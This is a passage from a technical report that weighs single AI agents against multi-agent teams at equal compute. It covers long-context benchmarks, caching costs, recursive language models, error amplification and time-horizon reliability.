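| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
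| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, the models could not do useful reasoning, and most teams did better than the single agent. From 500 tokens upward, the single agent had the best average, although three of the teams almost matched it at 10,000. Those teams also used more of their allowance. On FRAMES with Qwen3 and the highest limit, the single agent and the ensemble both scored 26.3%, but the single agent used about 1,300 reasoning tokens per question and the ensemble about 5,600.

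The single agent did not always score highest. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on MuSiQue and the single agent scored 41.9%. A single agent instructed to weigh several interpretations first scored 45.5%, so part of the gap came from how much reasoning the model did. The limits are approximate for Gemini, because Google treats them as a guide and the token counts it reports can be several times the length of the visible reasoning.

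The single agent and the sequential team made different mistakes. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 that the team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other possible answers. This sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed, but at other times the team drifted from the question.

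For questions like these, one agent is a sensible default. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a model reading a company's files, because the prompts contained only the question and the models answered from what they had learned in training. Every member of a sequential team also saw the original question, so the handovers could lose only earlier reasoning. The agents also had no tools, which some other equal-compute studies allow.

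### Damaging the context on purpose

Tran and Kiela tested whether teams gain when a model reads its context poorly. They ran Qwen3 on MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000 tokens, let it write its reasoning, damaged that text, and had it answer from what remained. Without damage, the single agent scored 26.0% and the sequential team 22.9%. Each cell below gives the single agent's score, then the team's.

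| Share of the reasoning damaged | Replaced with random tokens | Masked | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24.3 / 21.7 | 23.4 / 22.1 | 24.5 / 22.1 |
| 50% | 23.1 / 22.3 | 22.3 / 22.3 | 21.6 / 21.9 |
| 70% | 20.0 / 22.5 | 22.0 / 23.1 | 22.9 / 21.5 |

The team most clearly outperformed the single agent when random tokens replaced 70% of the reasoning. The team's performance barely fell, possibly because each step ended with a short written result that the random tokens did not replace. Adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences made little difference to either system, and the single agent still performed better.

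These results fit the theory, but the team won only when the text was extremely damaged, and then by at most 2.5 points. Text with 70% random tokens is also a poor imitation of a long codebase, in which every line is intact and most lines are irrelevant to the current step. The experiment with irrelevant sentences is closer to that situation, and the single agent kept its lead in it. But that experiment used only 30 such sentences, while an agent may have to read hundreds of thousands of tokens.

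### Finding a fact and reasoning over the whole text

The leading models of late 2026 can take in about a million tokens, or roughly 700,000 English words. OpenAI lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, of which up to 922,000 can be input. In *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic lists 1 million for the model of that name. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM-5.3 also support up to a million.

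How well models use this space depends on the task. In OpenAI's MRCR test, the model has to find and reproduce a particular one of eight very similar passages in a text. In GraphWalks, the text is a long list of links between points in a network. The harder version requires a breadth-first search, in which the model starts at one point and follows links outward, so each lookup depends on the one before. The shorter texts have 256,000 to 512,000 tokens in MRCR and 256,000 in GraphWalks. The longer texts in both tests have up to a million.

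| Task | Model | Shorter texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a passage (MRCR) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| Find a passage (MRCR) | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| Follow links (GraphWalks) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Follow links (GraphWalks) | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

The MRCR scores come from OpenAI, and the developer site Agentpedia reports the GraphWalks scores from Anthropic's own tests. Mythos 5 is a restricted model with the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5, which Fable 5.2 has since overtaken. Willison suggested that GPT-6 Astra's result may mean OpenAI has overcome a long-standing problem with long context.

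That seems right for finding things, but following connections through a long text is still harder. GraphWalks also has an easier version, in which the model lists every point that links directly to a given point. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on this version and 79.4 on the search. The text was equally long in both, so length alone cannot explain the difference.

Qin and colleagues studied this difference on 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They describe each question by three properties. *Scope* is the share of the text that a reader needs for the answer. *Dispersion* measures how widely the needed passages are spread:

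dispersion = (unneeded tokens between the first and last needed passage) / (all unneeded tokens).

If a text of 100,000 tokens has two needed passages of 500 tokens each, one at the very start and one beginning 50,000 tokens in, the scope is 1%. The dispersion is 49,500 / 99,000 = 0.5, because 49,500 of the 99,000 unneeded tokens lie between the passages. *Depth* is the number of steps in the longest chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. If a question asks which of two films came out first, the model looks up two dates and compares them. The comparison depends on both lookups, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the depth is 2.

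Among texts of the same length, all three properties were associated with lower scores. Going from a fairly short text to a fairly long one lowered scores by about 1.1 points when the needed passages were close together and 2.0 when they were far apart. These differences are small, and something else may explain part of them, because Qin and colleagues compared existing questions instead of changing one property at a time. They also tested cheaper models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, rather than the leading ones.

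Half of their questions required less than 0.66% of the text. For questions like that, one agent could find the right passages and pass them on with almost no loss of information, so a single model that reads everything has little advantage. Reading everything matters more for jobs such as checking that hundreds of contracts agree with one another, but these jobs also have the widest scope and dispersion, and models do worst on them.

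Other tests from 2026 show *context degradation*, or loss of accuracy as the context grows, at much shorter lengths than a million tokens:

- *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models. Most declined steadily from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and beyond that some held up far better than others. Models that reason before answering scored higher at every length and lost proportionally less.
- *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) used texts of mostly 128,000 tokens. Models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on some of the easier tasks, but scores fell sharply on the harder ones.
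- *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Both used information in the middle of the text less well than information at either end.
- *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gave models chains of logical deduction with yes-or-no answers. Most declined sharply after 10 steps, some of them almost to the level of guessing. GPT-5.5 held up until 16.

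The deduction problems got longer as they got deeper, so the last result reflects both length and depth, though the problems still fit well within the models' context windows. None of these four tests included GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, and the newest models probably do better, as they do on MRCR. Current evidence supports trusting a leading model to find facts in a million tokens, but not yet to reason equally well over all of them.

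### The cost of rereading

An agent rereads its whole history at every step, so the amount it reads grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the agent reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the hundredth. Over 100 steps that comes to

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million tokens.

If ten subagents take 10 steps each, each one reads 2,000 × 55 = 110,000 tokens, and together they read 1.1 million, plus the summaries they exchange. They take the same 100 steps in total, but no subagent rereads the other nine's histories.

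Caching reduces this cost by reusing calculations for text the model has already read. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones. With caching, each token costs the full price only the first time the model reads it. In both designs, these first readings total 200,000 tokens and cost $1.60. Repeat readings cost a fortieth as much per token. The figures below exclude the model's output and any charge for storing the cache.

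| | One agent | Ten subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 10.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Cost without caching | $80.80 | $8.80 |
| Cost with caching | $3.58 | $1.78 |

Caching reduces the subagents' advantage from $72 to $1.80. Ten summaries of 1,000 tokens each would add about 8 cents to the subagents' bill. Background that every subagent needs, such as the main files of a codebase, can add much more, because the full price of reading it may be charged ten times instead of once. In this example, subagents become the more expensive design once that background exceeds about 26,000 tokens. Starting them all with exactly the same text can avoid much of the extra cost, because they can then share a cache.

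Caching saves processing only if the earlier text stays unchanged, as it does in mini-SWE-agent, and the system keeps using the same model. Cognition found that when its small model consulted a stronger one, the stronger model had to process the whole history from the beginning. Caching therefore favours one general model over several different models that need the same context.

Even with caching, the model must look back over everything stored to generate each new token, and Douglas noted in 2024 that this work grows in proportion to the length of the context. A cached token can also distract the model as much as any other. Once caching has removed most of the difference in price between long and short contexts, accuracy is the better reason to give a subagent a short one.

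### When a job outgrows the window

Many jobs are too long for any context window. An agent that uses 2,000 tokens a step fills a million-token window in 500 steps. The usual remedy is *compaction*, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The data processing inequality applies to this summary just as it does to a message between two agents. For example, the summary may leave out why an earlier repair failed, and the agent may try it again.

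OpenAI introduced another method for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its coding agent. The model keeps notes from one context window to the next instead of repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary. It can also search its earlier windows for details that the notes leave out. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes.

If the full history is saved and searchable, an agent can recover details that a summary left out. A team of agents can do the same if its members can search the original documents and one another's full records. But an agent may never search for a detail it doesn't know is missing, whether it is working from its own notes or another agent's.

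### Recursive language models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, take this idea further. Their system never puts the full text into the main model's context. It works as follows:

1. The software stores the text as a variable in a Python programming session. It tells the model only how long the text is, how it begins and how to get at the rest.
2. The model writes code to search the text, look at parts of it or cut it into pieces.
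3. The code can call a language model on any piece, or on thousands of pieces in a loop, and save the answers as further variables.
4. The main model sees only a short extract of what its code prints, so its own context stays small.
5. When the model has put an answer in a designated variable, the software returns it.

Zhang and colleagues compared their recursive system with GPT-5 reading the text directly, and with an agent that repeatedly summarised what it had read. GPT-5 could take in at most 272,000 tokens. The recursive system used GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on pieces of the text.

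| Task | Tokens | GPT-5 alone | Summarising agent | Recursive system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0 | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| Understand a code repository | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Combine facts from nearly every line | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| Compare nearly every pair of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the first task because the documents did not fit in its context window. The last task is a better test of reading, since its 32,000 tokens filled only about an eighth of the window. GPT-5 still failed it almost completely. A text of that length can contain very many pairs. Code can go through them one by one, while a model reading the whole text has to keep track of them all in its reasoning.

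The recursive system cost more than GPT-5 alone on the last two tasks, 43 cents against 14 and 33 cents against 16. On the thousand documents it averaged 99 cents, less than the estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for GPT-5-mini to read them all once, because it searched first and read selectively.

Much of the gain came from keeping the text outside the context, which a simpler agent can also do. When OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, had the text in a file, it scored slightly better than the recursive system, with 94.0 on the documents and 64.0 on the repositories. But it scored only 4.8 on the task of comparing pairs. Calling a model from inside a loop matters most when the answer depends on nearly every part of the text.

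The model also has to divide the work well. Zhang and colleagues tried the method on long reasoning problems with GPT-5.2, and the overall score rose from 38.7 to 50.6. However, the score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 in mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 in computer science. When people supplied hints on how to divide the problems, the score rose in every subject, to 65.6 overall.

When the called models could make further calls, GPT-5 did better at comparing pairs, but Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, did worse at combining facts. Qwen3-Coder often made errors in its code, and these spread to the deeper calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also describes redundant calls, long delays and runaway token use.

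Recursive language models support a different side on each of the report's two questions. They are evidence for several contexts, since a model that hands out pieces of a text can do better than the same model reading the whole text, even when it all fits in one context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a formal account in which each call opens a fresh context for one subproblem and returns only the answer. Subagents separate contexts in the same way. Recursive language models also avoid the worst consequence of the data processing inequality, because the main model can always go back to the original text.

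Recursive language models support the case for using one general model rather than several different ones. In the basic design, a model calls itself. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini for the pieces to save money, but it is a general model too. They also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of the method, which raised its scores by a median of 28% on tasks unrelated to the training. This specialised the model in managing long texts, not in one job such as law or customer service.

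GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models read long texts better, so the gains may now be smaller. But companies whose models can read a million tokens still divide large jobs. Anthropic presents Fable 5.2 as its strongest lead agent and says the model coordinated hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand, in the company's own tests.

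## One agent against many at equal compute

Token use grows with the number of agents, so a team may beat a single agent only because it used more tokens. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, reports both the gain and the extra token use. It describes Claude's Research feature, in which a lead agent plans an investigation, starts several subagents that search at the same time, and combines what they find. On an internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team found them by dividing up the search, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

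Anthropic also reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. If those averages apply to the test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. The number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. Anthropic concludes that teams help mainly because they can use enough tokens to solve the problem.

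A single agent might not have been able to use that many tokens well. The lead agent's context held only 200,000 tokens, so dividing the search among separate contexts allowed the system to use more. This is a weaker reason for using several agents now that leading models can read a million tokens and keep notes between contexts. Parallel searching also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, and that advantage is likely to last longer.

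Both models on the team were general ones, so the result is evidence for dividing work, not for specialised weights. Anthropic also warned that such teams are a poor fit for most coding, because less of it can be done in parallel and agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. *CooperBench* (2026) supports this warning, finding that coding agents that had to cooperate did much worse than one agent given the same total workload.

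### What else the extra tokens could buy

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, divides a team's gain over a single attempt into two parts:

team − single attempt = (team − *f*) + (*f* − single attempt).

Each term is an accuracy. *f* is the best accuracy that the same models could reach on the team's compute budget without communicating, for example by answering many times and taking the most common answer. The first bracket is the value of coordination, and the second is the value of using more compute. Nobody knows *f* exactly, but it is at least as high as the accuracy of any method that stays within the budget and uses no communication.

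Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies this to an earlier study of debate by Choi and colleagues, which covered 14 combinations of model and test. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But the most common of the five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time, about 3 points better than the debate.

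That comparison is conclusive because the vote cannot have cost more than the debate. To prove the opposite, that coordination helps, the single agent must have at least as much to spend as the team. Giving it one attempt for each member of the team is not enough, since the members also read one another's messages. For a debate in which each agent reads the others' latest answers, the number of single attempts that use the same number of tokens is

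*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*,

where *K* is the number of agents, *T* the number of rounds, and *r* the share of a single attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads.

Suppose five agents debate for two rounds and *r* is 0.5. Each agent makes one attempt per round, which gives 10 attempts. In the second round, each agent also reads four messages. Those 20 messages are each half as long as an attempt, so they add the equivalent of another 10 attempts. The debate uses as many tokens as 20 single attempts, four times as many as a baseline of five attempts. A third round would raise the total to the equivalent of 35 attempts.

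The formula counts tokens, not money. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, a token the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads, and the extra messages add only tokens that it reads. The two-round debate would therefore cost about as much as 13 single attempts, before any discount for caching.

### Work that divides and work that does not

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest comparisons of single agents and teams on tasks that require tools and many steps. Researchers from Google and MIT tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. They ran each model as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned work to three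 subagents and checked the results. In a decentralised team, three agents debated as equals. A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also let the subagents exchange some messages.

With six tests, this came to 260 combinations of model, design and test. The table shows the single agent's average score and how much two of the designs changed it. The changes are relative, so a rise from 40% to 60% would appear as +50%.

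| Test | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |

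Results ranged from a 70.0% loss in planning to an 80.8% gain in financial analysis, where the centralised team raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all tests and team designs was −0.3%.

The agents' records suggest why the results differ so much. Agents can research parts of a question about a merger separately: one can read the news and regulatory announcements, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. The single agent went through such material in sequence and covered less of it. But in PlanCraft, the task is to make an object in the game Minecraft, and a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object in three turns. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but only the third agent's work was necessary, because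 looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues report that single agents and teams used the same number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per trial on average, but other figures in their paper suggest a looser match. Centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average, while single agents took 7.2. Single agents also had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, even though overall success rates were almost equal, at 46.3% for centralised teams and 46.6% for single agents. If the teams did use more computation, their losses are stronger evidence against them. Their gain in financial analysis would be weaker evidence for coordination, since a single agent with more turns might have closed some of the gap.

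### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task's cases. The figure comes from a statistical model fitted to all 260 results. In that model, the main effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*P*,

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%.

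The exact position of the threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true value could be zero or negative. Results from the same test tend to resemble one another, and there were only six tests. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the *p*-value of the second number rose from 0.004 to 0.105, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

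The threshold still works fairly well as a practical guide. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which Kim and colleagues added in a later version, it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases. The 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". It is more useful for identifying when a team is unlikely to help than when one will. Teams rarely helped above 45%, although debate among equals raised the WorkBench score by 5.6%. Below 45%, the results in the table range from a large gain to a large loss.

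Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's analysis of debate offers one possible reason for such a threshold. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability 0.2, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability 0.1. Accuracy then moves towards

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 67%,

wherever it starts. Debate would help a group that begins at 50% and harm one that begins at 80%. These probabilities are invented, and real agents' chances of switching depend on how many others disagree with them. But the example shows how the same kind of discussion can help weak agents and harm strong ones.

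### Errors, prediction and mixed teams

In the best-known result from this research, Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralised teams, in which the orchestrator checks the subagents' work, amplified them 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They cannot mean that teams failed 17 or 4 times as often, because the single agents already failed more than half the time. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The ranking supports central checking, but the practical effect is closer to these smaller numbers.

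The statistical model explained about 37% of the variance in held-out results (a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373). A simpler version that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little. The full model did better at choosing among the five designs, identifying the best one in 87% of held-out cases. But it failed on three newer language models that Kim and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus, where it wrongly predicted for all three that the hybrid design would be best.

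Teams can still be useful as models improve. Among those newer models, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50%. The two models were equally strong on the same general measure of ability.

Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models in centralised teams on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5 with the much smaller GPT-5 nano scored 19% or 21%, depending on which was the orchestrator, while a team using only GPT-5 scored 34%. Mixing Gemini models reduced the score from 37% to 18% or 23%. Anthropic's models may be an exception. A team with the older Sonnet 3.7 directing Sonnet 4.5 subagents scored 42%. The paper gives two scores for the team using only Sonnet 4.5, 32% in a chart and 43% in a table, so mixing either helped considerably or made almost no difference. When agents debated as equals, mixed teams scored 2 points higher on average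 than teams using only the stronger model.

In all three families that Kim and colleagues tested, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents did slightly better than the reverse. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found instead that the orchestrator's capacity mattered more than the subagents'. It also found that teams of small models with different roles under one orchestrator could outperform much larger single models, even when the large models had tools. Kim and colleagues' result is weak evidence against the orchestrator mattering more, because the differences were only 2 to 5 points on 100 questions. Where to put the strongest model probably depends on whether dividing the work or doing it is harder.

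### The PACE audit and its experiments

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies, including a small part of Kim and colleagues' results and the tests by Tran and Kiela. On average, these configurations scored 3.2 percentage points lower than a single attempt by one model and 4.2 points lower than baselines that had several attempts or a matched budget.

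Changing the baseline matters most for results that seemed to favour teams. Five of the studies compared teams with both a single attempt and several attempts by one model, which gave 318 direct comparisons. Teams beat the single attempt in 123 of them, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the single model had several attempts. Many of the 53 were so small that they may have been due to chance.

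These averages describe only the nine chosen studies, six of which set out to test sceptically whether teams help, and not multi-agent systems in general. One study of debate supplied about half of the comparisons between a team and a single attempt by one agent. Without that study, the teams' average loss in those comparisons shrinks from 3.2 points to about half a point, and their average loss against the stronger baselines shrinks from 4.2 points to 2.9. Only one study found an average gain for teams against the stronger baselines, of 2 points, and it compared systems using roughly similar amounts of computation without matching the amounts on each question.

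Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran new experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, five copies that debated for three rounds scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate attempts scored 58.1% with about 14,000 tokens. The difference in scores is small enough to be chance, but the debate used more tokens without scoring higher. After debating, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate attempts, so someone who took agreement as a sign of reliability would trust the debate too much.

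All the agents in that experiment saw the same question, so their messages could not add information. In a second experiment, the agents received different facts. Each of the five agents received four facts that favoured a wrong choice and two of the six facts that favoured the right one. To see that the right choice was better, an agent had to combine its facts with those of the others.

| Method | Correct | Tokens per question |
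|---|---|---|
| 30 votes by agents that each see part of the facts | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate among agents that each see part of the facts | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| The same debate with messages from unrelated questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| One agent that sees all the facts | 92.5% | 777 |

Debate did much better than voting, but this doesn't show that communication helped, because random guessing among the four choices would have scored 25%. Agents did better with messages about other questions than with the real ones, probably because the real messages mostly repeated facts that all the agents had and reinforced the wrong choice. Every agent mentioned all of its private facts in only 6% of cases. The single agent with all the facts did far better with about a thirtieth of the tokens.

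This strongly supports giving one agent all the facts whenever they fit in its context. It is weaker evidence about current models, which are much better than Llama 3.1 8B at deciding what to pass on. The task was also artificial, with facts chosen so that anyone who left some out would be misled.

### A theory of when teams win

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, worked out when a team should beat a single agent with the same total budget. Their theory includes three limits on real teams: a context window holds only so many messages, messages lose information, and similar agents make the same mistakes. Because of the first limit, a large team has to work in layers, with groups of agents reporting to aggregators that report to further aggregators.

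The main result concerns yes-or-no questions. An agent's edge is the amount by which its accuracy exceeds the 50% it would get by guessing. Suppose a single agent with compute *x* has an edge proportional to *x*^β, and that organising *N* agents in layers multiplies each one's edge by *N*^*s*. If the total budget is *B*, each agent receives *B*/*N*, and the team's edge is proportional to

*N*^*s* × (*B*/*N*)^β = *B*^β × *N*^(*s* − β).

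A single agent that uses the whole compute budget has an edge proportional to *B*^β. The team therefore does better when *s* is greater than β, that is, when organising the agents adds more than giving the same compute to one agent would.

Suppose three agents report to each aggregator, which takes the majority answer. If the agents err independently and each has a small edge, the majority's edge is 1.5 times as large, so *s* = ln 1.5 / ln 3 = 0.37. If tripling a single agent's compute multiplies its edge by 1.3, then β = ln 1.3 / ln 3 = 0.24, and the team wins because *s* is larger than β. But if messages preserve only 80% of each agent's edge, the factor of 1.5 falls to 1.2 and *s* to 0.17, and the single agent wins. If messages preserve less than two thirds, each layer reduces the edge, and a team with many layers ends up close to guessing. Liu and colleagues call this sudden change from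 strengthening a signal to losing it a phase transition.

Shared mistakes have a similar effect. If all three agents always make the same errors, the majority is no better than one of them and *s* is zero, even with perfect messages. Teams with different weights may therefore have an advantage, because different models may make different mistakes. Better reasoning training favours the single agent if it raises β, because that agent then makes better use of extra compute.

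Liu and colleagues tested the theory in simulations that follow its assumptions, and compared its predictions in general terms with Kim and colleagues' results. They did not measure *s* and β for current models on real jobs. The theory therefore explains why teams sometimes fail, but developers can't yet use it to predict whether a particular team will fail.

### What these tests leave open about specialised weights

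Most of this research uses several copies of one model. Kim and colleagues mixed models in a few cases but did not fine-tune any. The results therefore mainly concern whether to divide work, not Bricken's suggestion to train small models for each part.

A direct test of Bricken's suggestion would compare one general model with a network of fine-tuned specialists on the same jobs, using the same total compute to train and run the models. None of these studies does that. Feng and colleagues compared two versions of a team, not a team with one general model.

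*Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an equal-compute test of the specialists themselves. It compares three models fine-tuned from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base, one for general use, one for physics and one for chemistry. Models of the same size need about the same computation per token, though their answers may differ in length. The general model matched or beat the specialists in every field of science, including physics and chemistry. The questions that only a specialist answered correctly were spread fairly evenly across fields, so a router could not have relied on the specialists' labels to choose a model.

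Other groups had built these specialised models for their own purposes, and Marjanović and colleagues did not fine-tune them on the kind of questions in the test. The result is a good reason not to choose a model by its stated speciality. It is less relevant to a company that trains a model on its own task, an approach that produced large gains in the tool-selection experiments.

Marjanović and colleagues also combined models from a pool of 23, either sending each question to one model or choosing among the answers of several. Larger pools were more likely to contain a correct answer, but the accuracy of the final answers nearly always fell as the pool grew, often below that of the best single model. Teams drawn from one family of models did best relative to their strongest member. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, the best single model scored 29.4% with one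 attempt. When a judge model chose among five attempts by one model, the best result was 36.5%. Asking one good model again was therefore usually a better use of computation than adding different ones. The models had no tools, and the methods of combining them were simple, so better coordination might change this.

Accurate models mostly answered the same questions correctly, but their mistakes were only weakly related. Liu and colleagues theorize that this kind of difference can help a team, but these systems did not gain accuracy from it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same pattern on a smaller scale, where combining Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B made the agents' errors less alike but improved the vote by only 0.3 points.

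The clearest result in favour of specialised weights comes from robotics. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) compares one control model trained on 100 tasks with a set of specialists, each trained on a smaller group of those tasks. The specialists succeeded in 40.6% of attempts and the shared model in 27.2%. Each attempt used only one specialist, chosen in advance from earlier evaluations, so the gain did not come from running more models at once.

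But the researchers also selected the best saved version of each specialist and adjusted how it ran, and they attribute the gain to both these choices and specialisation. The comparison does not show how the shared model would have done with the same tuning, or with as much training as all the specialists received combined. The researchers suggest distilling the specialists into one model, as DeepSeek did.

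## Reliability over long chains of steps

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. Supporters of both designs claim theirs is more reliable. In a network, developers can test each model separately and check the work as it passes between models, but every handover can also introduce errors.

### How errors add up

Engineers count reliability in "nines", so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the job, the chance of success is *p*ⁿ. Over 100 steps, two nines give 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%, and three nines give 90%. Over 1,000 steps, three nines give 37%. A job ten times as long therefore needs about one more nine at every step to keep the same chance of success.

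The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody repairs a mistake, but agents do repair mistakes. A coding agent, for example, runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of these mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

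The formula can also overestimate reliability. A mistake that stays in the agent's history can cause more mistakes in later steps, and accuracy tends to fall as the context grows even without such mistakes.

### How long a task the leading models can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model solves half the time (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly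 every 3.6 months.

A success rate of 50% is too low for most businesses. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and is equally likely to fail in every hour of work, it will succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 6 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 35 minutes.

The real drop may be steeper. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would have made the 80% horizon 44 minutes. GPT-5 probably found some short tasks hard for reasons unrelated to their length, and extra care at each step helps little with those.

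The time a person needs for a task is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length.

METR's software tasks have answers that a program or a person can check. Faisal reports that no model reached METR's standard on work that depends on judgement. Similarly, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

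### Humanity's First Exam

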